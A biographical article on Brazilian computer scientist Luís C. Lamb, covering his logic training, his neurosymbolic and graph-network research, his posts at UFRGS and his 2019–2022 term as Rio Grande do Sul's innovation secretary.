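# Luís C. Lamb: computer scientist, university administrator and state secretary for innovation

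## Training in logic in Porto Alegre and London, to 2000

Luís da Cunha Lamb is a Brazilian computer scientist and a professor at the Institute of Informatics of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre. Much of his research concerns how an AI system can learn from data and still reason in steps that a person can follow. From 2016 to 2018 he was in charge of research in the university's central administration, as pro-rector for research. He was the state of Rio Grande do Sul's secretary of innovation, science and technology from January 2019 to January 2022.

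Lamb's home page, *Luís C. Lamb*, gives his main interest as integrated machine learning and reasoning, or neurosymbolic AI. This combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic methods, which reason by explicit rules (older papers call it neural-symbolic computing). For example, a program might have to judge from a photograph whether an animal can fly. A neural network trained on thousands of photographs can tell a penguin from a gull in bad light, a skill that nobody knows how to write down as rules. But what it has learned is stored as numerical weights, which makes its answers hard to explain. A rule system that contains "penguins do not fly" needs no examples to give the right answer for every penguin, and it can print the rule it used, but it cannot interpret a photograph. In the simplest neurosymbolic arrangement, the network identifies the animal and the rules are then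 used to work out whether it can fly.

According to his CV, *Luís C. Lamb*, Lamb took a BSc in computer science at UFRGS in 1992, with one project on parallel sorting algorithms and another on interval mathematics, which is arithmetic on ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. He completed an MSc by research there in 1995 under D.M. Claudio, who had co-supervised the interval project. Its title was *A Categorical Approach to Sequential Machines Theory*. A sequential machine, such as a vending machine, reads symbols one at a time, and what it does next depends on the symbol and on its current state. "Categorical" refers to category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the structure-preserving maps between them, so the approach focuses more on how machines relate to each other than on the inner workings of any one machine.

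He then moved to Imperial College London, where he received his PhD in 2000 for *Labelled Proof Theory for Conditional Logic*, supervised by Dov Gabbay and Krysia Broda. The source for his two Brazilian degrees is his own CV. For the doctorate, the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Luís C. Lamb* gives the same college, year, title and supervisors, and the computer science bibliography dblp also lists the thesis, under *Luís C. Lamb*. Neither is a university record, but both agree with his CV.

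### The logic group around Gabbay

When Lamb finished his training in 2000, Gabbay had been pursuing a programme on labelled deductive systems for ten years. Introducing Viganò's *Labelled Non-Classical Logics* (2010), Gabbay recalled that he had presented the method to participants at Logic Colloquium '90, hoping to make labelling a recognised part of the culture of logic.

Computer scientists wanted to reason about time, knowledge, necessity and limited resources, and had built a separate logic for each, often with its own proof rules. Broda and Russo (1997), in *A Unified Compilation Style Labelled Deductive System for Modal and Substructural Logic*, point out that logics within a family often differ only slightly. The standard example is modal logics, which deal with necessity, knowledge or time and are usually interpreted over a set of possible worlds. The normal modal logics differ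 from each other only in the properties of the relation that connects the worlds, so writing a new proof system for each is wasteful.

To address this, Gabbay changed the basic unit of a proof. In a labelled deductive system, as D'Agostino and Gabbay explain in *A generalization of analytic deduction via labelled deductive systems*, each formula carries a label, and the labels have their own algebra. The proof rules can then stay the same across a family of logics, and only the algebra changes from one logic to another.

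Several of the people who worked on this became Lamb's co-authors. Broda had been Gabbay's doctoral student until 1991, according to *Imperial College London* on Academic Tree, a database of supervisors and students. Alessandra Russo wrote her Imperial thesis on modal logics as labelled deductive systems in 1996. *Labelled natural deduction for substructural logics* (Broda, Finger and Russo, 1997) gave a uniform treatment of linear, relevance and intuitionistic logic. According to his page at City, University of London, Artur d'Avila Garcez studied engineering in Rio de Janeiro. He too then came to Imperial for a doctorate, which Academic Tree dates to 1996–2000 and lists under Gabbay and Broda, who also supervised Lamb. Lamb wrote about labelled proofs with Broda, Gabbay and Russo, and later carried such logics over into neural networks with Garcez and Gabbay.

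### Why "birds fly" needs a different "if"

Conditional logic is a logic for statements such as "if A, then normally B", which can have exceptions. To see why anyone needs one, take three facts and write them with the ordinary "if-then" of classical logic:

- if it is a bird, it flies;
- if it is a penguin, it is a bird;
- if it is a penguin, it does not fly.

Together they imply that a penguin both flies and does not fly, so all three can be true only if there are no penguins. Adding "Tux is a penguin" produces a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so the program can then prove any statement, true or false.

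Listing the exceptions, so that a bird flies if it is not a penguin, an ostrich, a chick or injured, does not solve the problem, because the list has no natural end. The program must also prove that Tweety is none of these things before concluding that Tweety flies, when all it knows is that Tweety is a bird. The problem comes from a principle of classical logic called strengthening the antecedent. If "if A then C" is true, then so is "if A and B then C", whatever B is. So "birds fly" implies "birds that are penguins fly".

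A conditional logic drops this principle. In Boutilier's *Inaccessible Worlds and Irrelevance* (1991), the formula $A \Rightarrow B$ means roughly that B is true in the most normal situations in which A is true. This presupposes an ordering of situations from more to less normal. For example, there might be three situations. In the most normal, the animal is a bird but not a penguin, and it flies. In the next, it is a penguin and does not fly. In the least normal, it is a penguin and flies. The first is the most normal situation with a bird, so "birds normally fly" is true. The second is the most normal situation with a penguin, so "penguins normally do not fly" is also true. The two statements do not contradict each other, even though every penguin is a bird.

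Boutilier acknowledges that this has a drawback, since one can no longer conclude from "birds normally fly" that green birds normally fly. Greenness is obviously irrelevant to flying, but the premises don't rule out that green birds are exceptional in the way penguins are. His own remedy is to prefer models in which every situation is as normal as the premises permit, so that a green flying bird counts as being as normal as any other unless there is information to the contrary.

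Some strengthening is still valid. The axioms in *Uniform Labelled Calculi for Conditional and Counterfactual Logics* include a principle, often called cautious monotony, that allows one to add a condition that itself normally holds. If birds normally fly and normally have feathers, then feathered birds normally fly. The principle does not allow the same inference about green birds, because birds are not normally green.

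### A labelled derivation

A label marks the point at which a formula holds. In Broda and Russo's notation, $\alpha : \lambda$ means that the formula α holds at the point λ. For example, a point is a possible world in a modal logic, and the stock of resources needed to establish α in a logic of resources. The proof can also contain statements about how the points are connected, and the rules operate on formulas and labels together.

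A short example in the style of the Imperial group is the proof that if birds normally fly and birds normally have feathers, then birds normally do both. The arrow notation comes from *A Sequent Calculus and a Theorem Prover for Standard Conditional Logics*, which is by other researchers. In this notation, $x \xrightarrow{\text{bird}} y$ means that, seen from situation x, y is one of the most normal situations with a bird in it. Two rules govern the conditional $A \Rightarrow B$. If $A \Rightarrow B$ holds at x and $x \xrightarrow{A} y$, then B holds at y. To prove $A \Rightarrow B$ at x, one introduces a new label y, assumes nothing about y except $x \xrightarrow{A} y$, and derives B at y.

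| Step | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird ⇒ flies : x | given |
| 2 | bird ⇒ feathers : x | given |
| 3 | $x \xrightarrow{\text{bird}} y$ | assumption, with y new |
| 4 | flies : y | from 1 and 3 |
| 5 | feathers : y | from 2 and 3 |
| 6 | flies and feathers : y | from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | bird ⇒ (flies and feathers) : x | from 3 to 6, giving up the assumption |

Step 7 is legitimate because y was new. The proof doesn't depend on which of the most normal bird situations y is, so the result holds for all of them. Step 6 applies the ordinary rule for "and" at a single place.

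A proof of the bad conclusion, that birds which are penguins normally fly, must begin by assuming $x \xrightarrow{\text{bird and penguin}} y$. Getting "flies" at y from line 1 requires $x \xrightarrow{\text{bird}} y$, which the proof does not have. The calculus allows one arrow to be exchanged for another only where the two conditions are provably equivalent, and "bird and penguin" is not equivalent to "bird". So the proof stops there, because the labels keep the most normal penguins separate from the most normal birds.

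The algebra of labels makes explicit the ordering of situations that the arrow hides. Write R(v, u) for "u is at least as normal as v". Boutilier defines $A \Rightarrow B$ as true if there are no A-situations, or if there is some A-situation v such that B holds at every A-situation at least as normal as v (including v itself). Suppose v is such a situation for "birds fly" and w is one for "birds have feathers". Boutilier requires any two situations to be comparable, so either R(v, w) or R(w, v). If R(v, w), then by transitivity any bird situation at least as normal as w is also at least as normal as v, so it has both feathers and flight. This makes w the situation we need to conclude that birds have feathers and fly. If R(w, v), the same argument works with v.

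The argument relied on R being transitive and connecting all situations, neither of which has anything to do with birds. A labelled system puts both properties in the algebra, and Broda and Russo use a single rule to bring the algebra's consequences into a proof. If we drop the requirement that all situations be comparable but keep the definition, the principle fails. For example, one situation might contain a flying bird without feathers and another a feathered bird that cannot fly, with neither situation more normal than the other. Both premises are then true and the conclusion is false. Dropping the requirement therefore gives a different logic without changing the rules for "and" and "if".

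### From the thesis to the 2004 book

This work was published as a 41-page article, *Labelled Natural Deduction for Conditional Logics of Normality* (Broda, Gabbay, Lamb and Russo, 2002), in the *Logic Journal of the IGPL*. Lamb describes it as a summary of the first part of his thesis. Natural deduction is the style of proof in the table above, where one makes assumptions, reasons from them and later gives them up. The logics are presumably Boutilier's, since the phrase "conditional logics of normality" is his. In *Conditional Logics of Normality as Modal Systems* (1990), Boutilier showed that such logics are equivalent to extensions of the modal logic S4. That equivalence makes them suitable for labelling, because the group already knew how to label modal logics. Broda and Russo, in *A Tableau Compiled Labelled Deductive System for Hybrid Logic*, confirm that the labels in the 2002 article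 stand for accessible worlds.

Lamb's CV also lists a two-page abstract on a first-order version, written with Broda and Gabbay for the Logic Colloquium in Vienna in August 2001. First-order logic has "all" and "some", which are needed to talk about birds in general and not just Tweety. According to the CV, another large paper, on the second half of the thesis, was to follow. dblp lists no later article by him with conditional logic in its title.

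The same four authors instead published a book of more than 340 pages, *Compiled Labelled Deductive Systems* (Broda, Gabbay and colleagues, 2004). They argue that one framework can cover many families of logic, provided that first-order logic can express the semantics of each. "Compiled" refers to the translation of labelled formulas into first-order logic. The labelled formula "flies : y", for example, becomes a statement that the predicate "flies-at" is true of the object y. Further axioms give the meaning of the connectives; for instance, if "flies and feathers" is true at a point, then each half is true there. One set of labelled formulas implies another exactly when the translation of the first, together with the axioms, implies the translation of the second in first-order logic.

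This gives every logic in the framework the same definition of consequence and makes it easier to build theorem provers for these logics. But a labelled system can describe several worlds at once, so it can express more than the logic it started from. Its designers therefore have to show that it proves exactly the theorems of the original logic. Broda and Russo call this the correspondence property.

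The book develops the method for normal modal logics and for the "logic of elsewhere", in which a world has access to every world except itself. It also covers a fragment of linear logic, where a proof must use each assumption exactly once, Łukasiewicz's fuzzy logic, where truth comes in degrees, and the conditional logics of normality. Broda, Russo and Gabbay had already published a chapter in 2000 on modal, fuzzy and substructural logics, the last of which include linear logic. The book added the conditional logics, which were the subject of Lamb's thesis.

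## Research, collaborators and university posts at UFRGS, 2000 to 2018

By the time the book on labelled deduction appeared, Lamb had moved on to the problem of getting a neural network to carry out this kind of reasoning. In 2002 he, Garcez and Gabbay wrote an Imperial College report on a neural network for modal logic programs. According to Lamb's CV, the three extended the idea to time, knowledge and argumentation over the next five years.

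He was probably back in Porto Alegre by then. The CV does not give the date he joined the UFRGS faculty, but it lists his stays at Imperial and at King's College London from January 2002 onward as invited visits, which suggests that his job was elsewhere. In 2001 he also published a paper with T.A. Diverio, who had supervised one of his undergraduate projects at UFRGS.

### From a logic program to a neural network

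On his page at City, University of London, Garcez divides a neural-symbolic system into three components: representing knowledge in a network, revising it through learning, and extracting it from the trained network. Representation depends on a sound translation between rules and networks, so that the network computes what the rules imply.

A simple version of the translation needs only neurons that are on or off. Each neuron adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and turns on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Each rule becomes one neuron, with one input per condition. An input has a weight of 1, or −1 if its condition has "not" in front of it. The threshold is $k - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where k is the number of conditions without "not". If all the conditions hold, the sum is k and the neuron turns on. Each condition that fails lowers the sum by 1, so a single failure is enough to keep the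 neuron off.

For the rule "it flies if it is a bird and not a penguin", k is 1 and the threshold is ½. A bird gives a sum of 1, which turns the neuron on, but a penguin, also being a bird, gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the neuron stays off. "Not a penguin" means only that nothing has switched on the penguin neuron, so nobody has to rule out the exception first.

Several rules can lead to the same conclusion, so each conclusion gets its own neuron with a threshold of ½, which turns on if any of its rules does. The network then feeds its conclusions back in as inputs and runs again. From "penguin" it gets "bird" on one pass and "has feathers" on the next. If no rule contains "not", each pass can only add conclusions, so the process must stop. With "not", it may never settle; for example, the rule "p if not p" switches p on and off forever.

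So far this is a slow way to run a logic program, but it is useful because the weights can now change. Replacing the on-off neurons with ones that respond gradually lets ordinary neural network training adjust the weights to fit examples. Training then starts from the rules and may correct them.

Modal logic needs more than one such network, because a statement can be true in one possible world and false in another. Lamb and his co-authors used one network per world and linked them, so each network plays the same role as a label in Lamb's thesis. If n worlds are possible from world w, the neuron for "necessarily A" at w takes an input from the A neuron in each of those n networks. Its threshold is $n - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so it turns on only if A holds in all of them. The neuron for "possibly A" has a threshold of ½, so it turns on if A holds in at least one.

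### The muddy children

Garcez and Lamb wrote *Reasoning about time and knowledge in neural-symbolic learning systems* for the 2003 meeting of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. The paper addresses a puzzle about children with mud on their foreheads, the standard test for reasoning about knowledge. According to Lamb's home page, it includes a full solution.

Ana, Bruno and Clara have been playing outside. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can tell if they are muddy. The children answer truthfully and at the same time. Suppose Ana and Bruno are muddy and Clara is clean. Nobody can tell in the first round, but Ana and Bruno both can in the second.

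Ana sees mud on Bruno and none on Clara. If Ana were clean, Bruno would have seen two clean faces in the first round and known at once that he was the muddy one. He didn't know, so Ana concludes that she must be muddy. Bruno concludes by the same reasoning that he is muddy too.

The three children have eight possible worlds, one for each combination of muddy and clean. The father's announcement removes the one with no mud, which leaves seven. Silence in the first round removes the three with one muddy child, and silence in the second would remove the three with two. If all three children are muddy, they find out in the third round.

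The announcement makes a difference even though all three children could already see mud. Before it, Ana could not be sure that Bruno saw any, because if she were clean, he would be looking at two clean faces. Without the announcement, she could learn nothing from his silence.

To put this into neural networks, one can use a separate network for each child in each round. Ana's contains four rules. She knows that she is muddy if:

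- at least one child is muddy, and Bruno and Clara are both clean;
- at least two are muddy, and Bruno is clean;
- at least two are muddy, and Clara is clean;
- all three are muddy.

The other two children have matching rules. Links between the networks carry information from one round to the next. The "at least two are muddy" neuron turns on in round two if the "at least one is muddy" neuron was on in round one and none of the three children knew. By the recipe above, the "at least two are muddy" neuron has one weight of 1, three weights of −1 and a threshold of ½.

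| Round | Ana | Bruno | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best rule reaches 2, needs more than 2.5: off | same as Ana: off | best rule reaches 1, needs more than 2.5: off |
| 2 | "at least two, and Clara is clean" reaches 2, needs more than 1.5: on | same as Ana: on | best rule reaches 1, needs more than 1.5: off |

The networks get the right answer, but in this construction the designer did the hardest part. The designer had already solved the puzzle and wrote in the rule that leads from "nobody knew" to "at least two are muddy".

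In a 2005 paper on value-based argumentation, Garcez, Gabbay and Lamb similarly treated systems of conflicting arguments as neural-symbolic networks. Each argument can be a neuron that is on by default, and each attack on it a link with a negative weight. For example, one person argues that an ambulance may run a red light to save a patient, and another objects that drivers must obey traffic signals. If the audience ranks life above order, the objection fails as an attack and its link is removed. Two arguments of equal rank that attack each other cause the same problem as "p if not p", because both neurons switch on and off together. In 2014 the three published a model of this kind for legal decisions.

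### The 2009 book and the limits of the method

Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay brought this work together in a monograph, *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning* (2009). It followed journal articles on neural networks for modal logic, reasoning about time and knowledge, argumentation, and intuitionistic logic, in which proving that something exists requires constructing it.

These systems scaled poorly. The translation gives every individual fact its own neuron, which works for three children but not for a database. If "x is a parent of y" might hold between any two of 1,000 people, that relation alone takes a million neurons. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent takes a billion, one for each choice of three people. In the muddy children puzzle, written out as above, the number of rules per child doubles with each added child, so with 20 children each needs 524,288 rules. A single neuron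 could count clean faces instead, but translating rule by rule does not produce such a neuron.

Extracting the knowledge after training is also hard. The weights are no longer just 1s and −1s, and the direct way to find out which rule a neuron follows is to try every combination of its inputs, which means about a billion combinations for a neuron with thirty inputs.

Garcez, Lamb and Leo de Penning of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed a "neural-symbolic cognitive agent" for learning and reasoning online, which they presented in 2011. By 2014 they were applying it to transport systems, aiming to reduce CO2 emissions. Rafael Borges worked with them on networks that learn how a system changes over time, and on using such learning to revise software requirements.

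### Director of the institute and pro-rector

On 20 May 2010 the staff and students of the Institute of Informatics re-elected Flávio Wagner as director and Lamb as vice-director, according to the Instituto de Informática UFRGS's *Newsletter* (2010). Their slate was the only one and received 347 of 371 votes, though 1,116 people could have voted. The new term was for four years, and Wagner later thanked the institute for electing him twice "alongside Prof. Lamb", so Lamb had probably been vice-director since about 2006.

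ICSE 2011's *Luis Lamb*, a profile for a software engineering conference, lists him as associate professor and deputy dean, the English title he used for vice-director. UFRGS had held no competition for full professorships in more than a decade, according to the Instituto de Informática UFRGS's *Newsletter* (2011), so someone as senior as Lamb could still be an associate professor. In September 2011 the rector authorised two competitions at the institute, starting with the departments of applied informatics and theoretical informatics, the second of which is Lamb's. His CV now lists him as "Professor of Foundations of Computer Science and AI" but gives no date of promotion.

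Wagner left on 16 October 2011 to run the university's new science park, and Lamb became interim director with instructions to hold an election within 30 days. Three days later he signed an order, the Instituto de Informática UFRGS's *Portaria Nº 022 de 19 de Outubro de 2011* (2011), appointing two professors, an administrator and a student to run the vote for the 2011–2015 term. He presumably won, since the Instituto de Informática UFRGS's *Newsletter* (2012) lists him as director in June 2012, but the result and the date he stepped down are unconfirmed. He also studied management, earning executive certificates from the MIT Sloan School in 2010 and 2014.

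Lamb's CV lists him as pro-rector for research from 2016 to 2018. UFRGS's *Plano de Desenvolvimento Institucional* (2016), a ten-year plan that the university approved on 24 June 2016, still lists José Carlos Frantz in that post, so Lamb most likely took over in the second half of that year.

According to a much later profile, Creative Destruction Lab's *Luis Lamb*, he managed more than 2,000 research scholarships a year at UFRGS and launched programmes for low-income minority students. Creative Destruction Lab is a programme for start-ups that he advises as a scientist. No known UFRGS record confirms or contradicts either claim. The number of scholarships is plausible for a large university, because Brazilian research agencies pay for many student scholarships that universities then award, but in that case it mostly reflects the size of the office rather than anything Lamb changed. The new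 programmes would matter more, but that claim is harder to check because the profile doesn't give their names, starting dates or student numbers.

### A neural network for the travelling salesman

Lamb kept publishing while in office. The dblp database lists seven of his conference papers from 2018, three of them with Marcelo Prates, a student who had been his co-author since 2013. With another student, Pedro Avelar, they began working on graph neural networks, which process graphs by passing messages between connected nodes.

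Their best-known problem was the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns home. In the decision version, the task is only to determine whether a tour shorter than a given length exists. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed tour is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one on every map, and such a method would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other hard problems.

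In *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems* (2018), Prates, Avelar and colleagues, including Lamb and Moshe Vardi, a logician and computer scientist at Rice University, trained a graph network to answer this yes-or-no question. The paper appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in early 2019. The survey *Learning Combinatorial Optimization on Graphs* (2020) outlines the mechanism. Every city and every road gets a list of numbers, and a road's list includes its cost. The network then repeatedly passes messages between roads and the cities they connect and updates their numbers, so information about distant parts of the map gradually spreads.

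The network consists of a few trainable modules, which it reuses for every city and road. A larger map therefore needs more computation but no new weights, which avoids one of the problems with the older systems.

Prates and colleagues built the training data in pairs. For each map, they took the length of the shortest tour and set one target x% below it and another x% above it. For example, if four cities are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the shortest tour goes around the edge and has length 4. If x is 2, the network is given the square once with a target of 3.92, where the answer is no, and once with 4.08, where it is yes. Because every map appears with both answers, the network can't succeed by learning what "easy" maps look like, and would score 50% if it did not use the target.

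The paper concludes that graph networks are "powerful enough to solve" NP-complete problems that combine symbols and numbers. This is true only in a loose sense of "solve", which computer scientists normally use for a method that gives the right answer on every map. A trained network is right on only some of them, and it answers yes or no without providing a tour as evidence.

In principle, one could recover the tour from the network's yes-or-no answers. One would first find the shortest length for which the answer is yes, then delete the roads one at a time, checking each time whether a tour of that length still exists and restoring any road whose loss changes the answer. Ten cities have 45 roads, so this step takes 45 answers. If the network is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, all 45 will be right only about 64% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the chance falls below 1%.

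Others had already used neural networks on the travelling salesman problem. In *Solving the Kidney-Exchange Problem via Graph Neural Networks with No Supervision*, Pimenta, Avelar and Lamb (2023) trace this work back to Pointer Networks in 2015, which learn to reorder the elements of an input, such as the cities on a tour. A 2017 method that combined graph representations with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, also handled the travelling salesman problem and two other graph problems. Lamb's group added the decision version, learned from a single yes-or-no answer to each question.

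They soon applied the approach to graph colouring, the problem of deciding whether a given number of colours is enough to colour a graph so that no two connected nodes share a colour. In their neural network, each colour has its own list of numbers and starts out connected to every node, so that any node can take any colour.

Training still required the length of the shortest tour on every map, which meant solving the hard problem first. The method in the 2023 paper doesn't need such answers. The paper is about kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors.

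### Pronouns in translation and ethics in AI papers

Prates, Avelar and Lamb also wrote two papers in 2018 on the social aspects of AI. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, posted in September, is a case study of Google Translate. Some languages, such as Hungarian, use one pronoun for both "he" and "she". Translating the Hungarian "ő orvos" as "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor" therefore adds a gender that the original leaves out.

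A translator that always picks the more likely pronoun exaggerates the gender imbalance in a profession. If 60% of the people in a job are men, it will choose "he" every time, and the translations will leave out the 40% who are women. It is therefore useful to compare a system's pronouns with the actual share of women in each occupation, as well as with an even split.

The Register, a technology news site, covered the paper that month as an attack on Google Translate's sexist language. The study, published in *Neural Computing and Applications*, is about the service as it was in 2018 and does not measure today's translation systems.

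In the other paper, *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, the three counted ethics-related terms in the field's leading conferences and journals over time. Lamb says on his home page that the 2019 AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on the field, used the results.

Counting words is a quick way to cover decades of papers, but it is imprecise. A paper on biased hiring software might never contain the word "ethics", and another may contain it only because it notes approval from an ethics committee. Avelar and Lamb returned to the question with other colleagues in *Measuring Ethics in AI with AI*, which they posted in 2021. They built a dataset for the purpose and used AI to do the measuring.

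### Workshops, fellowships and honours

Neural-symbolic research was a small field for most of this period, and Lamb did much to keep it organised. He co-edited the proceedings of its main workshop, NeSy, in 2011, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2016, at first with Garcez and Pascal Hitzler. He also co-wrote the reports on two seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet for several days to discuss one topic. The 2014 seminar was on neural-symbolic learning and reasoning, and the 2017 seminar was on "human-like" neural-symbolic computing. He had written a paper on the field's "grand challenges and myths" for a Dagstuhl seminar in 2008.

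His closest collaborator throughout was Garcez, whom he visited at City University in London almost every year from 2002 to 2012. Lamb's CV lists, without dates, an honorary visiting fellowship there and an advanced research fellowship from CNPq, Brazil's national research council. In 2005 he, Garcez and three others edited two volumes of essays, more than 1,500 pages in all, for Gabbay's 60th birthday.

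A paper Lamb wrote with Diego Noble, Felipe Grando and Ricardo Araújo was nominated for best paper in 2015 at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation. It was about how a person's position in a social network affects the way individuals and groups solve problems. The nomination is the closest thing to a prize or medal on his CV.

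## State secretary of innovation, science and technology, 2019 to 2022

Eduardo Leite became governor of Rio Grande do Sul on 1 January 2019 and that month put Lamb in charge of the Secretariat of Innovation, Science and Technology (SICT). A state secretary in Brazil does roughly what a minister does in the federal government. The governor appoints secretaries and can dismiss them at will. Each runs a department and decides much of how it spends its money, but the state legislature has to approve the budget and any new law. How Leite came to choose Lamb is unconfirmed, though Lamb had just run research at UFRGS and was an obvious candidate.

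Lamb served for three years, and Alsones Balestrin succeeded him, according to the state government's review of the term (Governo do Rio Grande do Sul, 2022).

### How new the department was

Two later biographies credit Lamb with creating SICT. Creative Destruction Lab says he "founded" it, and ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, says in its profile *Focus Period Halmstad University 2026* that he "organized the department from scratch".

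Before Lamb took office, the state had a Secretariat of Economic Development, Science and Technology (SDECT), whose *Edital de Chamada Pública DCIT nº 01/2015* (2015) invited the state's technology hubs to apply for project funding. By the end of 2019, two departments had replaced it. The cabinet list in the Governo do Rio Grande do Sul's *365 Dias* (2019) includes one for economic development and tourism and another, under Lamb, for innovation, science and technology.

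Law 15.246 of 2 January 2019, Leite's second day in office, most likely made the split. According to the state gazette of the Governo do Rio Grande do Sul (2021), it amended a 2015 law on the structure of the state administration. The government's review of the term describes SICT as "recriada" (re-created).

Lamb therefore "founded" the department only in the sense that he was the first to head it in its new form. "Organized from scratch" is easier to defend, since the department needed programmes. But the institutions that would handle most of the money, the research funding foundation FAPERGS and the state university UERGS, already existed.

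The state had very little money at first. In 2019 it was spending 82% of its revenue on personnel, and it had paid its employees late or in instalments for 49 months. This probably explains why SICT's main early programme consisted largely of inexpensive work, getting people to meet and agree on plans.

### Inova RS

That programme was Inova RS, which organised the state into eight regional innovation ecosystems. An ecosystem means a region's companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups that might develop something together. Each region got a governing board, a strategic committee, a technical committee and three "innovation and technology managers" funded by FAPERGS grants. The managers first mapped what the region had. The board then agreed on a vision for the region's future and chose projects to fit it.

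The Secretaria de Inovação, Ciência e Tecnologia's *Balanço das Ações 2020* (2020), SICT's review of its second year, reports that all eight regions had their boards and committees in place by the end of 2020. By then, 653 people and more than 180 of the state's 497 municipalities had taken part. They had come up with more than 250 challenges and ideas and 89 strategic projects. The boards had prioritised 19 of these projects, and the programme had supported four innovation projects with a total of R$670,000.

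The figure of 89 projects measures planning. Four funded projects is a decent result for a programme that spent much of the year setting up committees during a pandemic, but it is a much smaller achievement than one might infer from the larger numbers.

Slides by the Secretaria de Inovação, Ciência e Tecnologia from after Lamb's term list 61 participating municipalities and 30 strategic projects in development. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 180 and 89, because "involved" in 2020 may have meant sending someone to a meeting, and a project in development is further along than one on a list.

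In 2021, Lamb presented a larger call for projects, worth R$4 million, in the Secretaria de Inovação, Ciência e Tecnologia's *Edital Inova RS 2021* (2021). Research institutions in the state had to apply with a partner, such as a company. Reviewers considered each project's budget, the jobs and businesses it might create, its fit with the region's vision and the strength of the partnership. They also applied smart specialisation, the idea that a region should invest in what it already does well instead of copying fashionable industries. One Inova RS project, at a university in Santiago, develops ways to trace honey from the Jaguari valley and prove that it is authentic.

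### Techfuturo, Startup Lab and the innovation law

Techfuturo was for more mature technology and larger projects. Its 2020 call offered R$5.6 million to companies and start-ups in the state and drew 140 applications, of which 37 reached the last stage of assessment.

In Startup Lab, which SICT launched in November 2020, established companies described problems and start-ups proposed solutions. By the end of 2022 the programme had selected 85 companies and 183 start-ups, but that count includes almost a year under Balestrin and doesn't measure how many pairings led to a product or a contract.

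SICT also ran several smaller schemes, including one for the video game industry and one to help food producers sell premium products, starting with beef. A teacher training pilot in late 2020 reached 21 teachers and 34 pupils.

The innovation law could outlast all of these. A federal law of 2004, which Congress revised in 2016, makes it easier for public research institutions to work with companies, for example by sharing laboratories. Brazil's constitution lets the states legislate on science and innovation alongside the federal government, so Rio Grande do Sul could write matching rules for its own institutions. Leite and Lamb took part in filing the bill with the legislature in 2020. In later slides, SICT presented the "Lei Gaúcha de Inovação" to mayors as a model for municipal laws, so the legislature presumably passed it. The date of passage and the final text are unconfirmed.

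### The R$112.3 million plan

On 30 September 2021, four months before Lamb left, the government launched "Avançar na Inovação" ("Advancing in Innovation"), a plan that promised R$112.3 million from the state treasury through 2022. The Governo do Rio Grande do Sul's *Avançar na Inovação* breaks down the sum as follows.

| Body | Purpose | R$ million |
|---|---|---|
| SICT | Techfuturo | 20.6 |
| SICT | Inova RS projects and managers | 14.6 |
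| SICT | shared test sites for new technology | 4.2 |
| SICT | video game industry | 2.48 |
| SICT | Startup Lab | 1.38 |
| FAPERGS | research networks | 30 |
| FAPERGS | regional technology clusters | 24 |
| UERGS | campus | 10 |
| UERGS | equipment for online teaching | 5 |

SICT's share comes to R$43.26 million, less than FAPERGS's R$54 million. The remaining R$15 million went to UERGS, partly for building works, which count as investment in innovation only under a broad definition.

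The money came from a much larger government-wide programme. According to the Governo do Rio Grande do Sul's *Balanço 2021* (2021), spending cuts and privatisations had made the R$4.39 billion programme possible. Innovation received about 2.6% of it. Lamb may well have argued successfully for that share, but there was money to share only because the state's finances had recovered.

Creative Destruction Lab's profile reports this as growth in science and technology investment "from $70,000 to $112 million". The second figure is almost certainly the state plan's R$112.3 million mislabelled as dollars. At the exchange rate of the time, about 5.4 reais to the dollar, that was worth about US$21 million.

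The starting figure of $70,000 is also doubtful. The Rio Grande do Sul government put investment in research, development and innovation at R$35 million in 2019, Lamb's first year. Spread over 2021 and 2022, the new plan comes to about R$56 million a year. On this crude comparison, investment grew by a factor of 1.6, whereas the biography implies a factor of 1,600. The two totals may not cover the same things, so the real increase could be larger. The $70,000 may have been a narrow budget line that was nearly empty when he arrived, but it can't have been all the state's investment in science and technology.

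It is harder to establish how much the state paid out. For roads, the government's 2021 report gives both the sum announced and the amount used by December, 58% of it. For innovation, it gives only the sum announced. SICT's later slides list R$112.3 million in "investments" for 2019 to 2022. This is exactly the sum in the plan, which suggests that somebody copied the figure instead of adding up payments.

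FAPERGS selected 14 research networks, one short of the planned maximum, and nine technology clusters. According to the government's review of the term, the full R$30 million went to the networks and the full R$24 million to the clusters. Techfuturo offered R$15.8 million in calls in 2021 and 2022, about three quarters of the planned amount. These are sums that the state offered or awarded, and a grant for a two-year project might not be fully paid until long after 2022.

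Much of the investment also came after Lamb had left. The cluster call dates from 2022, and at least R$21 million of SICT's own share was scheduled for that year. Lamb can take credit for helping to plan the investment, but Balestrin had to carry out most of it.

### Two pandemic committees

According to ELLIIT's profile, Lamb led the state's "scientific and data response" to Covid-19. The phrase covers two committees, which he led at different times.

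The first was the Scientific Committee, which advised the governor's crisis cabinet from March 2020. Leite asked for it, and SICT organised it after consulting university rectors around the state. The Governo do Rio Grande do Sul's *Comitê Científico de Apoio ao Enfrentamento à Pandemia COVID-19* (2020) lists 42 members, with Lamb first. They included the secretaries of health and planning, several rectors, and researchers from universities and hospitals. By the end of 2020 the committee had published 16 notes and answered seven consultations. SICT coordinated this work from the start, so the biography is correct on this point.

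The second was the Data Committee, which tracked the pandemic, made projections and supplied the figures for the state's restrictions. It drew on 123 specialists from 40 institutions. The committee's *Relatório Grupos de Trabalho do Comitê de Dados* lists Leany Lemos, who had been the state's planning secretary, as coordinator from March to December 2020. Lamb replaced her on 3 December.

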